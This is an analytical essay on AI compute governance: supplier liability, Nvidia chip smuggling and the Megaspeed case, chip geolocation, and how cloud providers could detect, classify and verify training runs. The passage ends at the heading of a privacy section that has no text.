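A supplier may have a financial reason to stay quiet. If it has invested in a developer, as Nvidia has in xAI, reporting a problem there could lower the value of its investment. A supplier with no shares still depends on its customers' payments, and its largest customer might respond to a report by switching providers. A legal duty to report makes switching less likely, because the new provider would have the same duty.

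Competition gives customers a reason to stay quiet too. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, which develops the rival Gemini models, and would presumably prefer not to describe its next model to Google in detail. A know-your-customer rule that covered customers' plans could force it to. Regulators could instead let developers report their plans to them directly, and ask suppliers to confirm only what their own records show. A supplier could also put its customer checks in a separate department, but outsiders would have to trust it to keep the information there.

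A supplier might also report a competitor too readily, or use a minor concern as an excuse to cut it off. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that badly designed rules of this kind give private firms a great deal of unaccountable power. A right of appeal to the regulator would reduce that danger, though a developer could lose weeks of training while waiting for an answer.

### Making suppliers responsible for their customers

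Penalising suppliers for a customer's misconduct is one way to change their incentives. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman 1986) uses the term "gatekeeper liability" for liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are typical examples. A chip seller can refuse a sale, and a compute provider can close an account. Refusal achieves little if the customer can easily go elsewhere, so gatekeepers should be most effective where there are few suppliers.

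Tuch (2017) points out in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* that gatekeepers may put more effort into avoiding liability than into preventing wrongdoing. One way to avoid liability is to avoid finding out about the wrongdoing. A simple model, which uses invented figures and is not taken from Kraakman or Tuch, shows when that would be profitable.

Suppose a chip seller earns *m* on a sale, and a buyer is bad with probability *q*. The seller can pay *c* for a check that always detects a bad buyer, and it refuses the sale if the check finds one. If the seller skips the check and sells to a bad buyer, the authorities discover the violation with probability *s* and may fine it *F*.

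If the law punishes only sellers that actually knew about the buyer, a seller that skips the check always keeps *m*. (US export rules define knowledge more broadly than this.) A seller that checks earns *m* only from good buyers and pays for the check, so its average profit is

(1 − q)m − c.

This is always less than *m*, so checking never pays. If the law punishes ignorance as well, the seller that skips the check can expect to earn m − qsF. Checking is then more profitable when

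(1 − q)m − c > m − qsF,

which simplifies to

sF > m + c/q.

Suppose a sale earns $10 million in profit, checking the buyer costs $0.1 million, 2 percent of buyers are bad, and a sale to a bad buyer has a 10 percent chance of being discovered. On average, checking costs the seller $0.3 million: $0.1 million for the check and $0.2 million in lost profit from refused sales. Skipping the check costs an average of 0.02 × 0.1 × F, or 0.002F, where F is the fine. For checking to cost the seller less, the fine must therefore exceed $150 million, 15 times the profit on the sale.

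Making the check cheaper would help less than improving detection. Even if the check were free, the fine would have to exceed $100 million, because the seller would still lose the profit from bad buyers. If the authorities discovered half of all violations, a fine above $30 million would be enough. But investigators may depend on the seller's own records, so a seller can lower its chance of being caught by keeping few of them. A duty to keep records would make this harder.

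Real checks also miss some bad buyers. If the check caught only half of them and the law fined sellers for the rest, the fine would have to exceed $200 million to persuade sellers to check. If the law instead excused every seller that had checked, a fine of $100 million would be enough. Sellers would even prefer this weaker check to a perfect one at the same price, because they would refuse fewer profitable sales. A law that excuses sellers that check therefore has to specify how good the check must be.

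The model leaves out honest buyers who dislike the questions and go to a competitor, and bad buyers who hide behind an intermediary. It assumes the seller can pay the fine, although a small reseller might go bankrupt. It also leaves out damage to the seller's reputation, which would make a lower fine sufficient. It calculates the fine that would make checking profitable, but doesn't show whether the harm prevented is worth the cost of the checks.

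Tuch discusses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels to make gatekeepers report their suspicions to a regulator. The proposal is based on rules against money laundering and would give immunity to gatekeepers that report in good faith. They would have less reason to avoid looking, because a suspicion is enough to trigger the duty and a report offers protection. But the immunity is difficult to design. If it is too narrow, the report can become evidence that the gatekeeper noticed warning signs and should have investigated further. Immunity that is too broad lets a gatekeeper report a suspicion and then stop checking.

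Tuch supports the proposal despite this difficulty, and would also encourage gatekeepers working on the same transaction to share information, because each alone may see nothing suspicious. For example, a developer that split an unreported training run among four cloud providers might look like an ordinary customer to each. Competing providers may be reluctant to discuss a customer with one another, and competition law could limit what they share, but they could instead send their records to the same regulator.

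## What do chipmakers know about where their chips go?

Chipmakers know what they sold and who paid, but their chips usually pass through server makers, distributors and data centre operators before reaching the company that will use them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the US Senate in December 2026 that there were "sources of leakages" along the way (Decoding Fox News, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, 2026).

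### From the factory to the rack

Each chip leaves the factory with a serial number. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips also contain a secret key, written into them during manufacture, that lets a chip prove its identity electronically. A smuggler can move a label to another machine but would find it much harder to copy the key. Once a chip has left the factory, Nvidia has to piece together its movements from the records below.

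| Record | What Nvidia can learn | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and test records | Model and serial number of every chip | Everything after shipment |
| Sales records | Buyer, billing address, first delivery address | Later resales |
| Server maker's records | Which chips are in which server, and who bought it | Whatever the server maker keeps to itself |
| Distributor's reports | The next buyer | Later buyers, and false names |
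| Warranty claims | Who holds a broken chip | Working chips, and owners who use unofficial repair shops |
| Support requests | Who is having trouble, often with which machine | Owners who never ask |
| Software updates | At most, the network address of a download | Chips updated from a copied file |
| Site visits | Which machines are there that day | Closed boxes, and later moves |

Nvidia itself keeps only the first two kinds of record. It depends on other firms for the next two. Warranty claims, support requests and downloads are useful only if the chip's owner behaves like an ordinary customer.

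Even Nvidia's own sales records don't always show where its chips go. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 percent of revenue. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) takes these figures from the company's accounts, where Nvidia explains that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing. Goods worth at least $21 billion therefore went elsewhere. This figure doesn't measure smuggling, since a multinational may have good reasons to pay in one country for machines it wants in another, but Nvidia couldn't have distinguished such a customer from a smuggler by the invoice alone.

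A customer's address doesn't reveal who ultimately owns the company. In November 2026, CBS News reported on two Californian Nvidia customers with Chinese parent companies. *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* (Haslam, 2026) describes one as a "preferred partner" of Nvidia and says the other changed its name after the US government blacklisted its parent. A delivery to California crosses no border, so it attracts less attention than a shipment abroad. Chinese ownership doesn't prove that any of these companies' chips left the United States, but a seller would want to know about it before deciding what else to ask.

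### What Nvidia checked at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, has become the main test of how much Nvidia knows about its customers. Alice Huang founded it in 2023. Nvidia approved it within four days of its founding, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts its purchases since 2023 at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, including more than 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.

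Four days is very little time to find out who is behind a new company. In *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) later used corporate records to trace Megaspeed through a complex set of companies to past Chinese state investment. That connection would have been a reason to examine such a large customer more closely, though it doesn't prove that chips were diverted.

Jensen Huang told senators that he first heard in 2024 of a US investigation into Megaspeed, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported that they had found no evidence for the claims of diversion. Some equipment was still in boxes, awaiting installation. According to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026), Huang testified that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general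 counsel, stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes.

Investigators also influenced the timing. They asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no-sell" list the following month. It is unclear how much the boxes and the request each contributed to that decision. When a senator asked when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department that it was stopping sales, Huang did not know.

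According to Shalev's *US Intelligence Finds More Spy Contacts at Nvidia's Buyer* (2026), Teter told the House of Representatives on 2 December 2026 that the inspections had shown a real cloud business. This may well be true, but a company can run a real cloud business and still sell some of its machines to somebody else.

Site visits are better at confirming that chips are present than at discovering that some are missing. If inspectors walk along the racks and compare each serial number with Nvidia's sales records, everything they see may match, because the diverted machines are elsewhere. They need to start from the sales records, pick machines at random and ask to see them. Suppose that 2 percent of a large customer's servers have gone to China. The chance that a random sample of 50 includes at least one of them is

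1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64 percent,

and with a sample of 150 it rises to about 95 percent. The inspectors would also have to count an unopened box as a missing machine until somebody opened it.

Nvidia appears to have tightened its checks since then. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) describes a report that the company sent out field inspectors, phoned customers to check that their businesses were genuine, and cut its list of authorised buyers after pressure from Washington.

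A chipmaker's ban doesn't necessarily cut off a customer's supply. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the date Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Server makers and distributors can have machines in stock or on order, and may keep supplying a customer unless Nvidia makes them stop. The imports were not in themselves diversion to China, but they show how little control a "no-sell" list can give.

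### The reported call to the Commerce Department

Singapore's government detained Alice Huang in 2025. Bloomberg reported that late that summer Teter called Jeffrey Kessler, an undersecretary at the US Commerce Department, to ask whether the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, was involved. The report alleges that BIS staff were then restricted in investigating Megaspeed and had to send all their requests to Nvidia through Kessler. The Justice Department eventually asked BIS to pause its case. *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises these claims and Nvidia's reply.

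The order of events doesn't prove that the call caused the restrictions. A prosecutor may ask another agency to pause its work for ordinary reasons, such as protecting a criminal case. But if the restrictions were real, they made it harder for BIS to use Nvidia's sales records, which were probably the best place to start looking for missing chips.

The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List in November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia's own ban. Exporters need a licence to sell controlled goods to listed companies. The department acted on suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US blacklists Megaspeed*. Weaker chips may escape the restriction, according to Shilov (2026) in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. The listing reflects official suspicion, not a court's verdict,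 and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

### Serial numbers in Chinese loan filings

In December 2026 The New York Times published the most detailed public evidence so far. The newspaper found nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui that have ties to Alice Huang and her family. The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), which carries the investigation, explains how the reporters found the servers.

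The reporters read hundreds of pages of filings to China's central bank in which borrowers listed servers they had pledged as security for loans. The filings don't name Nvidia, but they give the machines' serial numbers. The reporters looked these up on the websites of two server makers, Super Micro in California and Gigabyte in Taiwan, to find out which processors the machines contained.

Most had H100 or H200 chips, and 28 servers had Blackwell processors, Nvidia's most advanced widely available chips. The United States does not allow sales of the H100 or Blackwell to China. It has allowed sales of the H200 since December 2025, but many of the filings predate the change.

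Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Bonifacic notes in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (2026) that Bloomberg traced one rack to Gigabyte.

Super Micro told The New York Times that it did not do business with the companies linked to Alice Huang's family. That is compatible with the filings, because servers often pass through several middlemen. Gigabyte asked to see the records and said it was looking into the matter. Nvidia did not respond. In a separate case in March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three men tied to Super Micro with running a scheme to divert servers to China. Super Micro says it is cooperating with the government.

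The serial numbers are strong evidence because they come from the borrowers' own paperwork and match real products. But a borrower could pledge a machine it no longer has, and a serial number doesn't show which firms handled the server on its way to China. An investigator would trace the route by asking the server maker who first bought each machine, then questioning each later buyer in turn. Nvidia could start the same search from its own records, but it would need the server makers' help to match its chips to their machines.

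### From "no evidence" to "leakages"

In May 2025, when journalists were reporting that China was obtaining Nvidia's best chips, Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" of diversion. He pointed out that one of the company's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. That weight is a poor safeguard, because a buyer can hire a freight company to move the system. Caro recounts that Huang also said buyers "monitor themselves very carefully".

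Huang gave a different answer to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. According to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened the hearing by describing reports that advanced American chips were going to Chinese-owned companies. Asked whether there was smuggling, Huang replied, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR describes this as the first time he had publicly acknowledged the smuggling.

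Huang admitted that smuggling happens, but not that Megaspeed did it or that Nvidia broke the law. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing chips on to China or planning to. He "did not believe" that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and he promised that Nvidia would continue to investigate. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of lying about smuggling and about having counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. The hearing did not settle her allegations.

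The defence depends on what Nvidia believed, so what officials had told the company matters. Gioino reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) that a Republican senator has demanded the relevant Commerce Department letters. These could show whether Nvidia received specific warnings or only general questions.

Huang also told senators that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates "through media reports, just as you are". Although Megaspeed was its largest customer in Southeast Asia, Nvidia apparently knew little about who was involved beyond Megaspeed itself.

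### How many chips have reached China?

The New York Times's count is a minimum for a small group of companies. H100 and H200 servers usually hold eight chips each, so 400 servers would contain about 3,200 chips. Those companies could have more, because the filings include only machines used as collateral for loans.

Trade figures cover more machines but are weaker evidence of where they ended up. Megaspeed's reported purchases work out at roughly $35,000 per GPU, including the surrounding hardware. At that price, the $787 million of later imports would be about 23,000 GPUs, or fewer if they were newer, more expensive models. All of them could have stayed in Southeast Asia.

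The Information, a technology news site, has reported a much larger figure. Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang allegedly helped bring about at least $7.5 billion in chip shipments to Chinese companies. Yildirim repeats this as an allegation. The figure is well above the reported value of everything Megaspeed bought, so if both are right, other buyers must account for some of the shipments.

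The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because no one can observe much of the smuggling directly.

An AI training run of 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 70 million H100-hours. Someone who connected the 140,000 H100s in one place could finish it in about three weeks, whereas the 3,200 chips would need two and a half years. Smugglers' customers are probably scattered, so 140,000 chips are unlikely to end up in one place, but a small overall rate of diversion could still matter if one developer obtained most of the diverted chips.

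### Finding a chip by the delay of its signal

A chipmaker could check a chip's location remotely instead of relying on other firms' records. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long this took. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is random, and a machine closer to the landmark can't answer in the chip's place because it doesn't have the key.

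Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A signal has to go there and back, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the landmark is

200 km/ms × (round trip in ms) ÷ 2.

A chip that replies over fibre after 10 milliseconds is within 1,000 kilometres of the server that contacted it. It may be much closer, since cables take detours and equipment adds delays. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip look further away, but a reply sent over fibre can't travel faster than light does in fibre. Radio signals travel about 50 percent faster than that, so a cautious verifier would set the limit at 1,500 kilometres.

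This is accurate enough for many purposes. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. Confirming that a chip is in Hanoi is harder, because the city is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. The landmark would have to be in or near Hanoi, and the reply would have to arrive within about a millisecond.

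A slow reply proves very little, because either congestion or a move to China could cause it. Getting no reply also proves very little, since the chip may be in China, switched off, or still in a box like some of Megaspeed's equipment. A verifier would therefore treat the lack of a reply as a reason to visit. The method also fails if somebody extracts a chip's key and uses it to make another device close to the landmark pose as the chip, though this should be difficult with a well-designed chip.

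### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

On 30 November 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", must use its Fleet Intelligence software. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) reports that the tool is free and that Nvidia also plans to apply the Commerce Department's new remote-access rules worldwide.

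The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and combines signal delay with other data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It checks the chips' identity and location for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia is also creating a chief compliance officer position that will report to Huang and the board, Stanciuc reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

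This is a substantial change, but 100,000 GPUs is fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly bought. The requirement also leaves out customers in the United States, such as the two in California. Smugglers can decline to install the software, so Nvidia will have to check which of the chips it sold are reporting and track down the ones that aren't.

The Chip Security Act, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a legal requirement. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days after passage to require that export-controlled AI chips have a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip had gone to another place or user, or had been tampered with. Chipmakers would send these reports only to BIS, which would not have to ask for them.

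The Act had not become law by early December 2026. At the hearing, Scott told Huang that several senators had export control legislation that belonged in the annual defence bill, and urged him to support it. Warren accused Huang of lobbying successfully against similar provisions the year before.

### Security, privacy and lost sales

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building back doors or "kill switches" into chips would help hackers and hostile governments. This objection is serious for a chip that can be disabled remotely, but much weaker for a location check, which needs only a signed reply and no power to stop the chip or read its data. The software that sends the reply could still have flaws, so independent researchers should be able to examine it, and customers should be able to run it separately from their own work.

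The privacy objection depends on what else the software collects. Figures on power use and activity could show Nvidia how busy a cloud company is, and perhaps when its customers are training a large model. Nvidia invests in some cloud companies and supplies their competitors. A narrower design would send only the chip's identity and the measured delay, and could send them to an auditor or BIS instead of Nvidia. It would be less useful to customers who want help running their machines, but they could choose to share more.

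Nvidia could also lose sales if foreign buyers distrust chips that report their location to an American company. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. Buyers elsewhere might turn to Chinese chips or to another American supplier. A law covering every American chipmaker would remove the option of switching to another American supplier, and Nvidia's large market share leaves most customers with few good alternatives for now. Nvidia's decision to impose its own software on foreign neoclouds suggests it considers the risk bearable, at least while Congress is threatening something stricter.

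Even a perfect location check would not catch developers who get around the export rules by using chips in another country over the internet. In Hendrix's transcript, Scott also cites reports that Chinese developers were doing this with advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Only the company renting out the chips could know who was using them.

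## What can a cloud provider see of its customers' work?

A cloud provider can learn much more about how its chips are used than the chipmaker can, because it keeps the machines in its own building and bills customers for the time they use. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) studied the privacy policies of large and small compute providers and interviewed six providers about the data they collect. The table summarises their findings.

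| Record | Does the provider keep it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, network addresses | Yes | Often |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power draw, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by running the work less efficiently |
| How busy each chip's processor and memory are | Some providers do | Partly, by running the work less efficiently |
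| Code, training data, model settings | No | The provider has no copy to check |

Providers generally don't open customers' code or data unless the customer agrees, the system needs repair or the law requires it. They also see less of how busy the chips are when they rent out "bare metal", servers on which the customer controls all the software. Even then, they run the network and know how many machines they have rented out.

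A cloud provider's own business records can reveal some of what a customer does, as a review at Microsoft showed. In August 2025 the Guardian reported allegations that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had examined its own financial records, documents and messages, but not the customer's files. It found evidence for parts of the report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services.

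Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. An outside law firm later confirmed the findings, also without looking at the files, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Microsoft's records therefore gave it enough reason to cut off a customer but could not show what the customer had stored. Microsoft also began this review only after journalists told it where to look.

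### Securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers could help regulate AI in four roles, including securer and record keeper. As securers, providers protect developers' models with guards, firewalls and up-to-date firmware. The researchers think these measures usually stop opportunistic thieves but would almost certainly fail against hackers backed by a state. As record keepers, providers store information about customers and their use of compute, which investigators could consult after an incident.

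A verifier compares those records with what the customer says it is doing. An enforcer refuses service or cuts it off. Providers can easily close an account, but they can't block a particular model without inspecting the customer's code or data.

The main advantage of regulating cloud access instead of chip sales is the ability to cut off service. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) points out that a seller cannot change how a chip is used after exporting it, whereas a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time. If providers took on this power, they would themselves need supervision. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks and perhaps licences.

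Verification starts with the customer's identity. Providers may hold identity documents, bank details and tax numbers, as well as the time zones and network addresses from which people log in. A determined customer can fake much of this. For risky customers, banks carry out "enhanced due diligence", which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the beneficial owner. Doing this for every cloud account would be too expensive, but proposed know-your-customer rules could concentrate on the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model.

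### Counting a customer's operations

"Compute accounting" is the researchers' term for estimating how many operations a customer has used. The simplest method combines the chips and hours on the bill with an assumed utilisation, the fraction of their top speed that the chips achieve. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds. At a top speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40 percent utilisation, the total is

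10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

The provider may not know the utilisation, so it can try several values.

| Utilisation | Total operations |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 60% | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| 100% | 7.8 × 10^25 |

The uncertainty hardly matters in this example, because every total is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's 10^26. Without measuring anything, the provider could tell a regulator which threshold the customer might have crossed. The exception is training with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chips' top speed, so the total would reach 10^26 at about 64 percent utilisation. If the customer had half as many chips, the totals at 20 to 60 percent utilisation would run from 0.8 to 2.3 × 10^25, and the provider would need a better estimate of utilisation to tell whether the customer had crossed the EU's threshold.

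Heim and colleagues say that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 percent utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. That appears too high, since about 38,000 would be enough at the same utilisation if each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. A provider that used the higher figure to decide which customers to examine would miss some that could cross the threshold.

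A provider can narrow the range by reading counters inside the chips that record how many instructions the chips have carried out, or by measuring how fast data moves in and out of the chips' memory. Power draw is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

Even an exact total leaves open what the customer did with it. The 3.1 × 10^25 operations could be one large training run, which would put the model above the EU's threshold. They could also be three runs of 9 × 10^24, each enough to train a model of 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, with some compute left over for experiments. All three models would be below the threshold. Or the customer may have trained nothing. Running a finished model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the same compute would let a model of that size process

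(3.1 × 10^25) ÷ (2 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14 tokens,

or about 160 trillion.

The bill would be the same in all of these cases. The network layout offers a clue, because chips without fast connections between them can't easily work on one large model. Internet traffic offers another, since a model that answers users' questions has to exchange data with them, while a large training run needs little contact with the internet. The total computing billed is an upper limit on any single run in the provider's own data centres, but the provider can't tell from it whether the customer started training the model somewhere else.

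### Telling training from other work

Training leaves physical traces because it involves more operations than running a finished model. In each training step, the chips calculate the model's output (the forward pass), work backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and then adjust the parameters (the optimiser update). Running a finished model requires only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as running the model.

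Researchers call the task of recognising these traces workload classification. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that was 95 percent accurate at telling apart AI workloads with ten different model designs. They warn that such results came from tidy laboratory data, and that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that the earlier studies had not tested customers who were trying to hide their work.

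Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have since run that test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine basic readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It detected 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of other work.

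That false alarm rate is a problem if hidden training is rare. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs that customers have declared as something other than training, and 10 of them are secretly training. The classifier would catch about 10 and also flag 30 legitimate ones, so only one alarm in four would be correct. These rates are for 30-second readings, and a provider that watched for days could average out many chance errors. But a legitimate job that resembles training would probably keep resembling it, so the provider should ask the customer about a flagged job before reporting it.

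Over five rounds, the researchers also invented ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier to catch them. They slowed the chips down, imitated cryptocurrency mining, and mixed training with running finished models. In the last round they used the classifier's internal workings to design the disguises, some of which escaped detection up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining on other attacks of this kind, the classifier caught between 43 and 87 percent of those it had not seen. It caught at least 99.6 percent of training spread over several chips, because the traffic between the chips revealed it. That is encouraging for regulators, since frontier models are trained on many chips.

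A cloud customer normally can't tamper with these readings, because the provider controls the underlying system, but a company that owns its machines can replace them with false ones. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp therefore clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, running finished models and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on.

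They tried four disguises. A classifier trained on three of them caught at least 99 percent of training under the fourth, except when the fourth hid short bursts of LoRA, a method that adapts an existing model by training a small set of added parameters. In that case it caught between 48 and 88 percent. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power that the optimiser update causes raised detection to at least 98 percent. LoRA matters less for compute thresholds because it changes an already trained model.

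Disguise also cut the speed of training by 28 to 69 percent, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. If the same held for thousands of chips, a $140 million training run would cost about $195 million to $455 million. That might be too much for a company but not for a government breaking a treaty. The study covered one chip and models of up to 21 billion parameters, so nobody yet knows whether the method works as well in a data centre running much larger jobs.

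### Proving what a chip did

Developers could also prove what they had computed, so that the provider wouldn't have to guess. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes between checking the work a developer declares and searching for work it has left out. Bills and classifiers can help with the search, at least in data centres that the authorities know about. A proof can confirm details of the declared work that a bill doesn't show.

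One approach uses a protected part of the chip called a trusted execution environment, which Nvidia's H100 has. It keeps the customer's code and data secret from the provider, and can sign a statement about what the chip ran. A developer might use this feature to show that it had tested a model for dangerous abilities without revealing the model. In 2024 Heim and colleagues considered this promising but not yet proven in real data centres.

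Similarly, a zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics to convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular model produced an answer, that a developer carried out each training step correctly, and that the training had some stated property, such as adding the promised noise to protect people's privacy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single answer, because training lasts a long time, often involves randomness and takes vastly more computation.

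Proofs about the finished model avoid much of that burden. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer publishes a digital fingerprint of its model and then proves that this model achieves a claimed score on a set of texts, without revealing its parameters. An auditor would learn how well the model performs on those texts but not how much compute the developer used, so the proof can't show whether the model crossed a compute threshold.

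Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, keep a running record of the training instead. At each update their software stores fingerprints of the model and of the data, and it repeats a random 1 percent of updates to see whether the results match. If a developer falsifies *k* updates, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^k,

which is 63 percent for 100 false updates and 95 percent for 300. A long training run has many thousands of updates, so a developer could get away with falsifying a few but not a large share.

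An auditor with access to the model and the training data can use the record to check whether a particular text was included in training or left out. In the main tests, keeping the record made training at most 19 percent slower and used at most 11 percent more memory. The largest model tested had about 2 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The fast version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a disguised program running on the developer's own computers, but a well-funded developer might manage to do so.

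This kind of proof covers only training runs that the developer discloses, so a regulator would still need the provider's billing records to look for undisclosed ones.

### Encryption, split work, resellers and private data centres

Encryption does the least damage to oversight through the cloud, because it hides code and data, which providers seldom read anyway, but not the number of chips, the hours they run or the power they draw. A provider can still account for the compute its customers use, but it cannot inspect a suspicious job directly unless the customer agrees to supply a proof.

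A customer that spreads its work over several providers is harder to detect. If the customer in the earlier example divided its 3.1 × 10^25 operations equally among four providers, each would see about 7.8 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly, but newer methods need much less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model whose developers trained it over the internet and synchronised the machines only once every 38 minutes. When machines exchange data this rarely, a provider has little to notice.

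Heim and colleagues replied in 2024 that each new generation of models needs about ten times more compute, so a developer would have to find more than ten large providers to stay below a threshold set just above existing models. That argument has weakened. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 models used fewer than 10^26 operations, so a developer could split a run of that size among far fewer providers, or not split it. Training over the internet is still far from the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Splitting a big run among large cloud data centres with fast connections between them is probably more practical.

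Providers could catch work that a customer splits between them by comparing records. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the other names. Providers would use it only for customers close to the threshold. The technique fails if the customer opens each account under a different company name, so it depends on good identity checks.

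Resellers create a similar problem. When a reseller rents 10,000 chips and sublets them, the provider still counts the chips and hours correctly, but its bill names the reseller rather than the users. Those users might be 500 small businesses or one developer that wants to stay hidden. Classification would help distinguish these cases, but only the reseller can identify its customers. Requiring resellers to keep the same records as providers would preserve oversight, although a regulator may struggle to enforce that requirement against a small reseller abroad.

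The case is weakest for developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, because a developer that wanted to mislead a regulator could alter its usage records to match its claims. Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and protection for whistleblowers. Rahman and Tajdari's approach would need chips whose readings the owner can't alter, signed messages to carry those readings to the regulator, and protection for the monitoring software itself. With the power probe, an auditor wouldn't have to trust the owner's software, but would have to install the probe on the owner's premises and probably keep watch over it. Regulators would therefore be relying on inspections of these companies rather than on a cloud provider.

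### The privacy objection

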